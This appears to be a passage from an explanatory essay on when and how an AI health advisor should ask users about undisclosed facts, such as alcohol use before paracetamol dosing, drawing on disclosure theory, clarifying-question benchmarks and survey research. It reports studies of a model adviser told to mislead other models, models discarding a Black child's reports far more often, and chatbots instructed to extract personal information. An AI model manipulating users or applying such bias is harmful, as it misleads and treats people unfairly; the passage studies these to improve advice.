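In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection in an experiment where an informed sender chose what to show from a larger pool of verifiable evidence. The results matched the main qualitative predictions of economic theory, so people do seem to select evidence roughly as it predicts, at least when the game gives them a clear reason to influence somebody.

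### Patients and persuaders

How much of this applies to advice depends on what the user wants. A seller wants the buyer to think highly of the product whatever its quality, but most people who ask about paracetamol want advice that is right for them. Someone who hides their drinking because they are ashamed to disclose it isn't trying to get a bigger dose, and they are the one who suffers if the advice is wrong.

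Unravelling starts when people with good news share it, which makes everyone else's silence suspicious. A light drinker with back pain has nothing to gain by mentioning how little they drink, and may not know that alcohol matters. If light drinkers stay silent, heavy drinkers can too without revealing how much they drink.

A user who wants approval is more like the seller, because they gain if the advisor thinks they drink little, whether or not that is true. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a 2011 model by Dziuda that mixes strategic senders with honest ones, who always reveal all their evidence. An advisor also faces both kinds of user, but many of its honest users leave things out.

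Suppose that 10% of users who send a full history drink heavily, and that a fifth of all these users, whether or not they drink heavily, are seeking approval. Those seeking approval behave as the unravelling argument predicts: the heavy drinkers always leave out alcohol, and the rest always mention how little they drink. Among the other four-fifths, 30% leave out alcohol whether they drink or not. Out of 1,000 users, 44 heavy drinkers and 216 others don't mention alcohol, so the probability that a user who doesn't mention it drinks heavily is about 17%, compared with 100% if everyone were seeking approval. Even if a sizeable minority of users are seeking approval, an advisor would not have grounds for much suspicion of any one user.

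Scepticism works in a market partly because sellers learn that they lose by staying silent. Someone who asks an AI assistant one question doesn't know how it treats silence, so assuming the worst won't prompt them to be candid. The assistant will mainly end up giving worse advice to people who had nothing to disclose. Asking directly about alcohol is usually a better way to change what users report, because a user with nothing to hide is much less likely to ignore a question than to leave out a subject nobody raised.

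### Do language models allow for motives?

Large models can update their beliefs roughly correctly on evidence they are shown. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models acted as the court in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The larger models' beliefs about guilt correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer when they were given no instructions on how to update. However, the prosecution always eventually revealed all of the evidence, so the court never had to consider what was missing.

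Other experiments test whether models take account of why someone is speaking. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, began with a game in which two players estimated numbers from pictures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards the other player's answer when they had secretly seen it than when that player had offered it as advice, as people do. The models also gave the other player more weight when the two were cooperating than when they were competing.

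Next, the researchers had models judge recommendations about finance, property and medicine. The speakers differed in how close they were to the listener and in what they stood to gain. The researchers compared the answers with a formal model of a rational listener, which assumes that a speaker values a recommendation at

λ × (the listener's gain) + (1 − λ) × (the speaker's gain)

where λ is 1 for a completely altruistic speaker and 0 for a completely selfish one. The correlation with this rational listener was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models that reason at length before answering did worse, with 0.71 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did reasonably well when it was the one receiving the recommendation (0.79) but showed no sensitivity to motive when it was helping a user who had received it (−0.14), which is the role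 an advisor plays.

The models did much worse on real material. When Wu and colleagues tested them on transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, no model's correlation exceeded 0.2. Telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the best correlation to only 0.31. Results were worse for longer transcripts. A user's rambling message is probably more like those transcripts than like the tidy scenarios.

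These models are now old, but newer ones have a related weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks such as picking a genuine bargain from a set of listings that included a scam. Another model made suggestions as they worked. Without suggestions, each model solved 67% to 74% of the tasks on average. Suggestions from an adviser told to mislead them lowered this by about 41 percentage points. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the suggested actions from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), misleading suggestions scored −0.47 on average and helpful ones 0.54. The models could generally tell good suggestions from bad ones, but often didn't use that judgement unless asked.

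Warning the models that a suggestion might be manipulative recovered about 18 of the lost points but made them about 16 points worse at using good suggestions. Robinson and colleagues recovered more by splitting the work into separate queries. In one, the model extracts the suggested action. In another, it rates that action without seeing the adviser's message, and in a third, it decides what to do without any suggestion. A Bayesian formula then updates the trust placed in the adviser and weighs the two actions. This method recovered about 36 points, with a similar loss when the adviser was helpful.

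An advisor can be falsely suspicious, treating a candid user as if they were hiding or inventing something. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found that models can apply this suspicion very unevenly. Models had to work out which of two urns a coloured chip had come from, partly from another participant's report of a chip that the models couldn't see. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the models weren't told this and had to estimate the participant's reliability. If 80% of the chips in one urn are red and 80% in the other are blue, seeing a red chip multiplies the odds of the red urn by 4. This participant's report of a red chip should multiply them by about 2.1, so the report is useful evidence.

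The models discarded the report altogether in 13% of sessions when the prompt didn't describe the participant, 17% when it described a white elementary-school boy and 77% when it described a Black elementary-school boy. Their outputs typically cited impartiality as the reason. Warning them that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the discard rate, though it seems a natural instruction to give a cautious advisor.

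Feedback worked better than warnings. When Arnold and colleagues had models play twelve rounds and told them after each one whether the report had been true, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records fell below 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in four of the five model configurations tested. The human receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment also needed repeated feedback to judge silence properly. AI assistants seldom get this feedback, such as learning whether a user who asked about painkillers was a heavy drinker.

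## When is a question worth asking, and which one?

An advisor that suspects a gap can ask about it, but every question takes the user's time, and some answers would make no difference to the advice. Decision theorists compare questions by their value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the advisor knows the answer before deciding. Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966. In terms of expected loss:

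value of a question = expected loss of the best advice without the answer − expected loss of the best advice with it

The second term is an average over the possible answers, with the advisor choosing the best advice for each one. Leaving aside the downsides of asking, the value of a question can't fall below zero, because the advisor can always ignore the answer. It is zero if the advisor would give the same advice whatever the user said.

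### Asking about alcohol

If the advisor doesn't ask a question, the full dose in the painkiller example has an expected loss of 10 (a 10% chance of losing 100) and caution has an expected loss of 4.5 (a 90% chance of losing 5), so caution is best.

Now suppose the advisor asks whether the user has three or more drinks a day. Suppose also that 40% of heavy drinkers deny it and that everyone else truthfully says no. Among 1,000 users, the total losses would be:

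| Answer | Heavy drinkers | Others | Total loss from full dose | Total loss from caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60 | 0 | 6,000 | 0 |
| No | 40 | 900 | 4,000 | 4,500 |

Caution is clearly right for users who say yes. Of those who say no, 40 in 940 (4.3%) are heavy drinkers, just few enough that the full dose is the better advice. The average loss is then 4.0 per user, 0.5 less than without asking. If everyone answered truthfully, asking would reduce the loss by 4.5, to zero. The 40 false answers per 1,000 users therefore remove eight-ninths of the question's value.

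The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. If the advisor doesn't ask, everyone gets cautious advice, which suits heavy drinkers whether or not they disclose their drinking. If it asks and believes the answers, 900 people avoid needless caution, but the 40 who deny their drinking get advice that could damage their livers.

If more than 45% of heavy drinkers denied it, a "no" would not be reassuring enough to change the advice, so the question would be worthless. It can also be worthless if the advisor starts out more suspicious. For the users who sent a full history but left out alcohol, the probability of heavy drinking was 25%. With the same rate of denial, it would still be about 12% after a "no", so caution would be best whichever answer they gave. Asking these users is useful only if the advisor can word the question so that more of them tell the truth.

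### Facts that matter and facts that only seem to

An answer can reveal a lot about a user without being useful. An advisor learns something about a heavy drinker by asking whether they prefer wine or beer, but the answer doesn't affect the dose. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can tell such facts from the ones that matter. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. An agent gets a request and incomplete records, and can question an operator who knows the missing facts.

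Planning tasks have the advantage that software can calculate what each missing fact is worth. Tang and colleagues used a measure called minimax regret. Take any plan and work out its loss if the fact is true and its loss if the fact is false. The larger of these is the plan's worst case. The fact's regret is the worst case of the safest plan:

regret of a fact = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if true, loss if false)

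A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that can't be carried out. If the same plan is best whether or not the fact is true, the regret is zero and there is no point in asking.

In the painkiller question, the worst-case loss is 100 for the full dose and 5 for caution, so the regret is 5. The advisor can calculate this even with no estimate of how many users drink heavily. The drawback is that a one-in-a-million fact gets the same score as a one-in-ten fact with the same losses.

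Bad news is worth asking about only if it would change what the advisor does. In one of the tasks, about blending sweets, the agent's records contain out-of-date prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Both true prices reduce the profit that the best blend can earn, so both can seem important. But only the maltose price changes which blend is best, so the glucose price's regret is zero once the other facts are known.

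To test whether agents could make this distinction, the researchers paired many of the relevant facts with "twins", similarly worded facts that don't change the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which affects the plan, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't.

The four models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did badly. With facts missing, 58% to 98% of their first plans could not be carried out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start. The three models that asked questions regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, only slightly better than an agent that asks at random. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned no more of the relevant facts than of the twins.

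The operator had instructions to answer only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" revealed nothing. Chat users have no such rule, so an open question might work better with them. But Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, and their behaviour suggests that an advisor shouldn't count on users to correct it. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. A simulated user that the researchers hadn't calibrated against people did this only 7% of the time.

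### When several facts are missing

How much a fact matters can depend on what else the advisor knows. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of zero for an agent that has only the records, but 0.141 for one that already knows the other missing facts. For the 10:00 return time, the same two figures are 0.353 and 0.007. An advisor that scores each question separately could therefore skip one that turns out to matter, or use a turn on one that an earlier answer has made almost irrelevant.

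*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, Harvard, 2026) tested whether models can estimate how much information they are missing, using 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The study classified problems by the number of facts needed to be sure of settling the answer. For example, suppose an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Asking whether it has gills is enough if it is a shark. But being sure of identifying any of the four takes three facts: whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers.

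On the logic problems, models almost never mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right set of facts to ask for more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only modestly.

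A bad first question did little harm if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which only the second question was about a needed fact ended with enough information nearly as often (within five percentage points) as those in which the first one was. When more facts were missing, the more successful models tended to keep asking for longer. This is a correlation across a few models, but it fits the other finding that models often stopped asking too early.

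The order of questions also mattered in medicine. For example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next, and models that asked such questions out of order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. An advisor should generally start with the question whose answer determines what else is relevant. For someone asking about paracetamol, that might be which medicines they are taking now, since one of them may already contain it.

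Huang and colleagues treated all questions as equally burdensome, and most of their problems had answers that followed with certainty once the facts were known. Neither is generally true with real users. The study included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed, but Ask2Decide's results suggest that choosing the right question is still difficult for some of their successors.

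### How often models ask

The ability to choose a good question is useful only if the model asks it. The older models that Su and Cardie tested rarely asked, although most could identify 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions when told to look for them. Some of that apparent skill may have come from a tendency to label questions ambiguous, because most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising clear ones. The models asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages. These passages improved their answers but couldn't clarify what the user meant, so an assistant with a good search tool may be more likely to overlook a gap in the user's account.

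In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete, real requests to a commercial assistant and made two vaguer versions of each. One version obscured what the user wanted done, and the other also removed details. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague versions. Larger models were not consistently better. A rate below 11% is low for requests that the researchers had deliberately stripped of information, though some of them may not have needed a question. A person who wants a laptop, for example, might be happy to start with a few suggestions.

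More worryingly, models often give specific health guidance too soon when a question lacks context but sounds harmless. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. It measured how often the models gave specific guidance when they should have asked a question, expressed uncertainty or sent the person to a doctor. Among questions that lacked context, this happened 5% to 36% of the time when the question sounded urgent and 73% to 96% of the time when it sounded harmless.

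The models seem to have responded more to signs of danger than to missing information. A question about taking paracetamol for back pain contains no sign of danger, so a model is likely to answer it straight away. Other models scored the replies, and the five models tested did not include the newest systems.

Newer models ask somewhat more, but often about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question 23.0% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 11.8%, and no other model more than 5%. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already said.

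Models also have trouble noticing missing information when the request doesn't hint at it. In *Asking but Missing* (2026), models had to turn plain-language requests into database queries. When they failed, most of their questions had been about real decisions, but they had missed many others, especially ones the request didn't hint at. A user who never mentions alcohol also gives the advisor no clue to ask about it. Rereading the message won't help, so the advisor has to start from the decision and work out which facts could change it.

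### Teaching models to ask

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to seek missing information. When Zhang and colleagues did this with one model, it asked questions in response to about 38% of the moderately vague requests and 47% of the vaguest, up from about 2%. But it also did so for 43% of the complete requests, so its questions became more frequent but not much better targeted. A safety instruction in the study by Handler and colleagues had a smaller effect, reducing inappropriate answers to the HealthBench questions by 4 to 8 percentage points, although it didn't lead to more needless questions.

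Training worked better. Zhang and colleagues had a strong model propose several possible questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user answer them. They scored each question on the facts it brought out immediately and on how well the conversation could go from there, with a deduction for every extra turn. They then trained a smaller model to favour the higher-scoring questions at each point. The trained model asked a question in response to 88% to 91% of vague requests and only 5.2% of complete ones. When the researchers left out the credit for later turns, the final answers covered less of what the user needed.

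These results probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated users always revealed a fact when the model asked the right question, and never falsely denied drinking, for example. Zhang and colleagues expect real people to be less cooperative.

A model may also notice that information is missing and try to answer anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On questions they should have declined to answer, the models needed at most about a quarter of that reasoning to identify what was missing, but they often kept trying to solve the problem. The researchers rewarded several small models for stopping once they had established whether they had enough information, which improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened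 the reasoning by 44%. Abstention here includes saying "I don't know" as well as asking for clarification, so the training doesn't necessarily produce a useful question. In the painkiller case, a flat refusal would give the user no information to act on.

### What a question costs the user

A model that asked about everything would be tiresome. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, offer a mathematical account of the trade-off. Users in their model have a number of yes-or-no preferences, and they fall into two groups with opposite tastes, though individuals may depart from their group on any item. The assistant can ask about some preferences and has to guess the rest. A user's benefit is:

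benefit = number of preferences − number of questions − number of wrong guesses

Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are the same size, and everyone shares their group's preferences. With no questions, the assistant gets half of the preferences wrong on average, for a benefit of 5. One question reveals the user's group and therefore all the other preferences, which raises the benefit to 9 after subtracting 1 for asking. If individual preferences are instead completely random, an answer doesn't help predict the others. Asking still subtracts 1 but prevents only half a wrong guess on average, so it is better not to ask.

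The best policy on average can serve unusual users badly. Suppose instead that there are six preferences and that 90% of users belong to one group. If the assistant assumes that everyone belongs to the majority, the average benefit is 5.4, but the other 10% get nothing they want. If it asks one question, everyone gets a benefit of 5, so an assistant that maximises the average won't ask. Park and colleagues show that a planner who is more averse to inequality will sometimes ask more questions, although in their model the best number of questions falls again if that aversion becomes extreme.

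Heavy drinkers are also 10% of users in the painkiller example, but they aren't overlooked in the same way, because a wrong guess about them is 20 times as bad as a wrong guess about anyone else. Park and colleagues count all wrong guesses equally, which may be reasonable for planning a holiday but would be a poor basis for medical advice.

People often like being asked. *Towards Better Health Conversations* describes Google's tests of a "Wayfinding AI" that asks people for context about their health questions. In the largest test, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with this system and with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. When they compared the two, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored the conversation and understood their goals. They had no clear preference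 on efficiency, ease of use or which they would use next time. Conversations about the cause of symptoms took about five turns with the Wayfinding AI and about three with the ordinary version.

These results are encouraging about delay, but they don't establish that the advice was better, since the study measured satisfaction. They are also weak evidence about abandonment, because participants had been told to spend at least three minutes with each system. The study excluded mental health, where a question is perhaps most likely to feel intrusive. The Wayfinding AI also had a different screen layout, with questions and answers in separate columns, which may account for part of the preference.

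The layout was chosen because only one participant in an earlier round of interviews had directly answered the system's questions. This was mostly because people overlooked them in long replies or took them to be rhetorical. One described them as "just questions for me to ask myself". A question that the user doesn't notice lengthens the reply without giving the advisor any information.

Answering an assistant's questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some recommendations broke a requirement the participant had seen in writing, for instance by proposing delivery in two weeks when the deadline was one week. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these faulty recommendations unchanged,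 compared with 39% for the others. They also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81.

Some of the extra trust was deserved, since the recommendations did reflect the preferences people had just given. But people were more likely to accept a fault in the part of the recommendation that a question had addressed (60%) than a fault elsewhere (43%). Someone who has just answered a question about alcohol may similarly assume that the assistant has checked everything else about the dose, including whether their cold remedy also contains paracetamol.

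Asking a question does the most harm when the user leaves before getting any advice. Suppose some users who get only a question in reply give up and take the full dose, as they had planned. Their expected loss is 10, compared with 4.0 for those who stay and answer. If more than one user in twelve leaves, asking does more harm than good. The advisor can avoid this by giving cautious advice along with the question, so that those who leave are no worse off than if it had never asked.

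Google's system similarly asks up to three questions at a time and gives a "best-effort" answer at every turn, according to the company's summary of *Towards Better Health Conversations*. This protects people who leave early only if the interim answer is safe for someone to whom the hidden fact applies. An answer that assumes the ordinary case would give heavy drinkers who leave early the wrong advice.

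### When to stop

An advisor should keep asking as long as a question or short series of questions is likely to improve the advice enough to justify the burden of answering. It should stop when no plausible answer would change its recommendation. Someone with diabetes who is vomiting and has missed their insulin needs urgent care whatever they say next, so the advisor should tell them that before asking anything else.

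The rule has to cover series of questions because the first one may not seem worthwhile. Park and colleagues found this in data on 5,000 people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi. They deducted 0.3 of a correct guess for each question. Asking one or two questions didn't improve the average outcome, so an assistant that considered only the next question would have asked none. Asking three did improve it, and four was the best number.

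The painkiller example works the same way. Suppose each question burdens the user by 0.6, in the same units as the other losses. Asking about drinking reduces the average loss by only 0.5, so it isn't worth doing on its own. But suppose the advisor follows up a "no" by asking the user to count last week's drinks, and half of the 40 heavy drinkers who denied it now give a truthful number. The average loss then falls from 4.0 to 2.0. Together, the two questions reduce the average loss by 2.5 and add a burden of about 1.2, so the advisor should ask both.

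Of the 920 users who have now said no twice, 20 (about 2%) are heavy drinkers. If those 20 would deny it a third time, another question would gain nothing and annoy 900 people who have already told the truth. The advisor should stop asking, give its recommendation, and state that it applies only to people who have fewer than three drinks a day.

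## How can a question be worded so that people answer it truthfully?

In the painkiller example, asking about alcohol reduces the average loss by only 0.5, because 40% of heavy drinkers deny drinking heavily. An advisor may be able to lower that share by rewording the question. Research on negotiation and surveys gives some idea of how much wording matters.

### Presuming a problem

Minson, VanEpps and colleagues compared three kinds of question in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (2018). A general question mentions no problem. The other two ask about a specific problem, one presuming that it doesn't exist and the other that it does.

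In one experiment, 219 people tried to sell a used iPod in an online chat. The buyer was really a script. The iPod had frozen twice and lost all its music, but the sellers had a reason to hide this because they expected a bonus of 5% of the price. When the buyer asked "What can you tell me about it?", 8% of sellers mentioned the problem. This rose to 61% when the buyer asked "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" and to 89% when the buyer asked "What problems does it have?"

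Two other experiments produced the same order. In one, 101 people played hiring managers who could earn a dollar by persuading a candidate to join a firm with many staff complaints. In the other, 900 people imagined a job interview and answered a question about their conduct at work, such as taking a sick day when they weren't ill.

| Share who admitted the problem | General question | Presumes no problem | Presumes a problem |
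|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct at work | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Hiring meeting | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| iPod sale | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |

The first row is lower at least partly because some of those people had nothing to admit, whereas every manager and seller did.

Of the sellers who got the general question, 93% mentioned a good feature, such as the protective case, compared with 23% of those who were asked what problems the product had. The hiring managers rated their own honesty about the same whichever question they got, so they may have felt that a vague question deserved only a partial answer. Similarly, someone who replies "pretty good" to "How is your general health?" may not feel that they have hidden their drinking.

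Minson and colleagues think that people use a question to judge the asker. On a five-point scale, sellers rated the buyer's knowledge at 2.30 after the general question, 3.19 after the one that presumed no problem and 3.72 after the one that presumed a problem. Their ratings of the buyer's assertiveness rose in the same order. A seller has less to gain by hiding a fault if the buyer already seems to suspect it and seems likely to press for an answer. The ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in honesty, but sellers gave them after answering, so the impressions may have formed afterward.

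This mechanism may be weaker for an AI assistant, since users know it can't see what they drink. It could pretend to know more than it does, but that would be deceptive. The experiments didn't test a specific question that presumes nothing, such as "Has it had any problems?" The rise from 61% to 89% probably overstates how much an advisor who already asks neutral questions would gain by presuming a problem.

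### Offending the person who answers

Presuming a problem can make the asker less likeable. In a fourth experiment, Minson and colleagues had 500 people imagine an interviewer asking how they used their time at work, and then rate the interviewer's warmth and competence. The average rating was 4.85 after a general question. It fell to 4.30 when the interviewer presumed that they used work time for personal email or social media, which is common, and to 3.77 when the interviewer presumed that they played online games, which is rarer. Presuming personal email or social media use produced more admissions than presuming the opposite (30% compared with 7%), but presuming games made little difference (2% compared with 1%).

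In the hiring experiment, there was a real problem, and managers thought no worse of candidates who assumed there was one. Einav Hart, who wrote the review *Questions and deception* (2022) with VanEpps, argues that people exaggerate the risks of asking sensitive questions, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

An advisor can give less offence by presuming a common behaviour instead of a rare one. Only 10% of users in the example drink heavily, but many more probably drink some alcohol. "How many drinks do you have on a typical day?" presumes only that the user drinks, and the advisor can tell from the answer whether they drink heavily.

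A supplementary experiment by Minson and colleagues supports asking for a number. Students answered questions about 23 risky or unethical behaviours, such as cheating on a test. Those asked how many times they had done each one admitted to 5.9 behaviours on average, compared with 4.0 for those whose questions were worded as "you haven't, have you?" However, the second group had to answer a follow-up question whenever they said yes, which gave them a small reason to say no.

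### Lessons from surveys

*Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, concludes that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment or repercussions. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite the review's figure that 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it.

Letting people fill in the answers themselves is one of the more dependable remedies for untruthful answers. *Asking Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (Yan, 2016) lists seven comparisons between self-administered surveys and interviews. Self-administration raised the reported figure in all seven, by between 8% (for having smoked at least 100 cigarettes) and 93% (for the number of sexual partners). A chatbot whose users type their answers probably has much of this advantage already.

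Normalising preambles, which tell people that a behaviour is common before asking about it, are less dependable. Yan describes experiments by Holtgraves and colleagues that used introductions such as "Almost everyone has probably committed vandalism at one time or another." Admissions rose in eight of 13 comparisons and fell in five. The preamble raised admissions of illegal drug use by 20% in one experiment and lowered them by 40% in another. For drink-driving, it lowered them in two experiments out of three. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reports that Peter and Valkenburg found no overall effect on reports of viewing sexual material, although people especially concerned about making a good impression did report more. The preamble may backfire by drawing attention to how sensitive the question is.

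Preambles have worked better when combined with milder answer options. In *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures*, Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues (2021) asked people in 12 countries whether they had broken health advice in the past week, for instance by having friends over. Half got a plain question with yes or no answers. The other half first read that some people had changed their behaviour and others hadn't, and could also answer "occasionally" or "only when necessary". Admissions were higher with the second version in 47 of 48 comparisons, by an average of 9 to 16 percentage points depending on the behaviour.

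Some of that increase may have come from offering three ways to say yes instead of one. In a related Canadian survey, the same format raised admissions by about 10 points for behaviour that broke official rules and about 3 points for behaviour that didn't. The smaller increase is a rough guide to how much the format adds when people have little to hide. Kluge (2022) raises a similar doubt about face-saving answers to questions on voting. Offering these answers cut the share of people who said they had voted by about 9 points in a US telephone survey and 6 in a German online panel, but listing the non-voting options first might have caused the drop.

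The range of answer options also affects what people report. In an experiment that Yan describes, people reported an average of 2.62 sexual partners over five years when the options stopped at "5 and more", and 5.33 when they went up to "100 and more". Without a list of options, the average was 3.12. A higher range may reassure people that their answer isn't extreme, but it may also raise their estimates. The averages alone can't show which answers were closest to the truth.

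Explaining why the answer matters can obviously help users who don't realise that a fact is relevant. The evidence is less direct for users who are hiding it. *Improving the accuracy of self-reported height and weight in surveys* reports that explicitly asking people for accurate answers can make their answers more accurate, as can extra assurances of confidentiality. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that heavy emphasis on anonymity can make people suspicious. They also point out that privacy doesn't help people who are reluctant to admit something to themselves. An AI assistant also can't promise confidentiality unless the company running it keeps that promise.

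The questions that need careful wording vary from place to place. *Addressing sensitivity bias in survey questions on sexual behaviour* compared direct and indirect questions among 2,270 adults in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania. It found signs of misreporting about drug use but not about alcohol. It would therefore be a mistake to assume a 40% denial rate among heavy drinkers everywhere.

### Randomised response

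Another approach conceals which question a person is answering. Warner introduced this method, randomised response, in 1965. Suppose 900 users, 90 of them heavy drinkers, each roll a die that nobody else can see. Those who roll a 1 or 2 say whether the statement "I drink heavily" is true of them. Those who roll anything else respond to "I do not drink heavily". If everyone follows the rules, the expected answers are:

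| Answer | Heavy drinkers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 30 | 540 | 570 |
| "False" | 60 | 270 | 330 |

The researcher sees only the totals, but can work backwards from them. If p is the share of heavy drinkers, then:

share answering "true" = p × 1/3 + (1 − p) × 2/3

so p = 2 − 3 × (share answering "true"). Here the share is 570 in 900, or 63.3%, which gives p = 10%. A developer could use this to estimate how many of the people who ask about paracetamol drink heavily, which is the prior that an advisor needs.

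The answer doesn't help the advisor with any individual user, because caution is better whether the user answers "true" or "false". Of the users who answer "true", 30 in 570 (5.3%) drink heavily, so the full dose has an expected loss of 5.3, compared with 4.7 for caution. Of those who answer "false", 18% drink heavily, so caution is better for them too. Changing the odds of getting each statement could make the answer more informative, but only by giving the user less protection.

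Even for populations, the method has a mixed record. Bursztyn and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which it raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 percentage points on average, but confused respondents can also raise the figure. When researchers checked the estimates against what people had done, accuracy varied widely, and some estimates were below zero, which is impossible. In experiments by Coutts and Jann, more than 79% of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous.

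### When the question suggests the answer

Wording that makes it easier to say yes can also produce a false yes. In a 1975 experiment that Minson and colleagues describe, Loftus showed people a video of a car and asked some of them how fast it was going when it passed the barn. The video had no barn, but a week later these people were more likely to remember seeing one than those whose question hadn't mentioned it.

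Misleading questions can create more false memories when a chatbot asks them. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) tested deliberately misleading questions in witness interviews. The questions produced false memories in 36.4% of responses when a generative chatbot asked them, 26.8% when a chatbot followed a fixed script and 21.6% in a survey. A week later, the rate for the generative chatbot was 36.8%. One suggested explanation is that its immediate feedback reinforced people's answers. An assistant that tells a user "yes, that fits" after each symptom could have a similar effect.

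The iPod and hiring experiments couldn't detect false admissions, because everyone in them had a real problem to admit. But for embarrassing behaviour, false denials seem to be the bigger risk. Bursztyn and colleagues compared answers to direct questions with records and found that people who had done something undesirable often denied it, while those who hadn't rarely said they had. Among Ugandan businesses that evaded tax, 85% denied it. Symptoms are probably different, because a user has less reason to deny them and may be unsure whether a vague ache counts, so a suggestion is more likely to lead them to say yes.

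Recent experiments with AI interviewers have mostly varied how the interviewers follow up. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025), a chatbot used four styles of follow-up question with 64 people. Of these, 38 preferred it to open-ended survey questions, but 15 noticed that it became repetitive. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) found that AI follow-ups led to more detailed answers, though respondents enjoyed the experience slightly less. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 American adults. Up to three AI follow-ups about immigration or tariffs also drew out more information, but may have influenced people's opinions. Opinions can't be checked against a record, so the extra detail isn't evidence of greater honesty.

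Questions that work well can also serve the asker at the user's expense. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots instructed to obtain personal information by asking directly, stressing benefits to the user, or offering something in return. An advisor should use persuasive wording only to ask for facts that its advice depends on.

### Rewording the painkiller question

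Suppose better wording cuts denial among heavy drinkers from 40% to 10%. Among 1,000 users, only 10 heavy drinkers would then deny their drinking and get the full dose. The average loss would fall from 4.0 to 1.0, and the gain from asking would rise from 0.5 to 3.5. These rates are invented, but they are close to those for iPod sellers: 39% hid the problem when the buyer presumed there was none, and 11% hid it when the buyer presumed there was one. Even cutting denial to 30% would triple the gain, to 1.5.

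Better wording also makes the question worth asking users who sent a full history but left out alcohol, 25% of whom drink heavily. When 40% of heavy drinkers denied it, caution was best whatever users answered. When 10% deny it, the advisor can recommend the full dose to users who say no, because only 3% of them drink heavily.

False admissions would reduce these gains only slightly. Each one causes a loss of 5, through needless caution, while each false denial causes a loss of 100. The new wording prevents 30 false denials per 1,000 users, so it would have to produce 600 false admissions to cancel the benefit. False admissions would do more harm if a yes sent the user to hospital.

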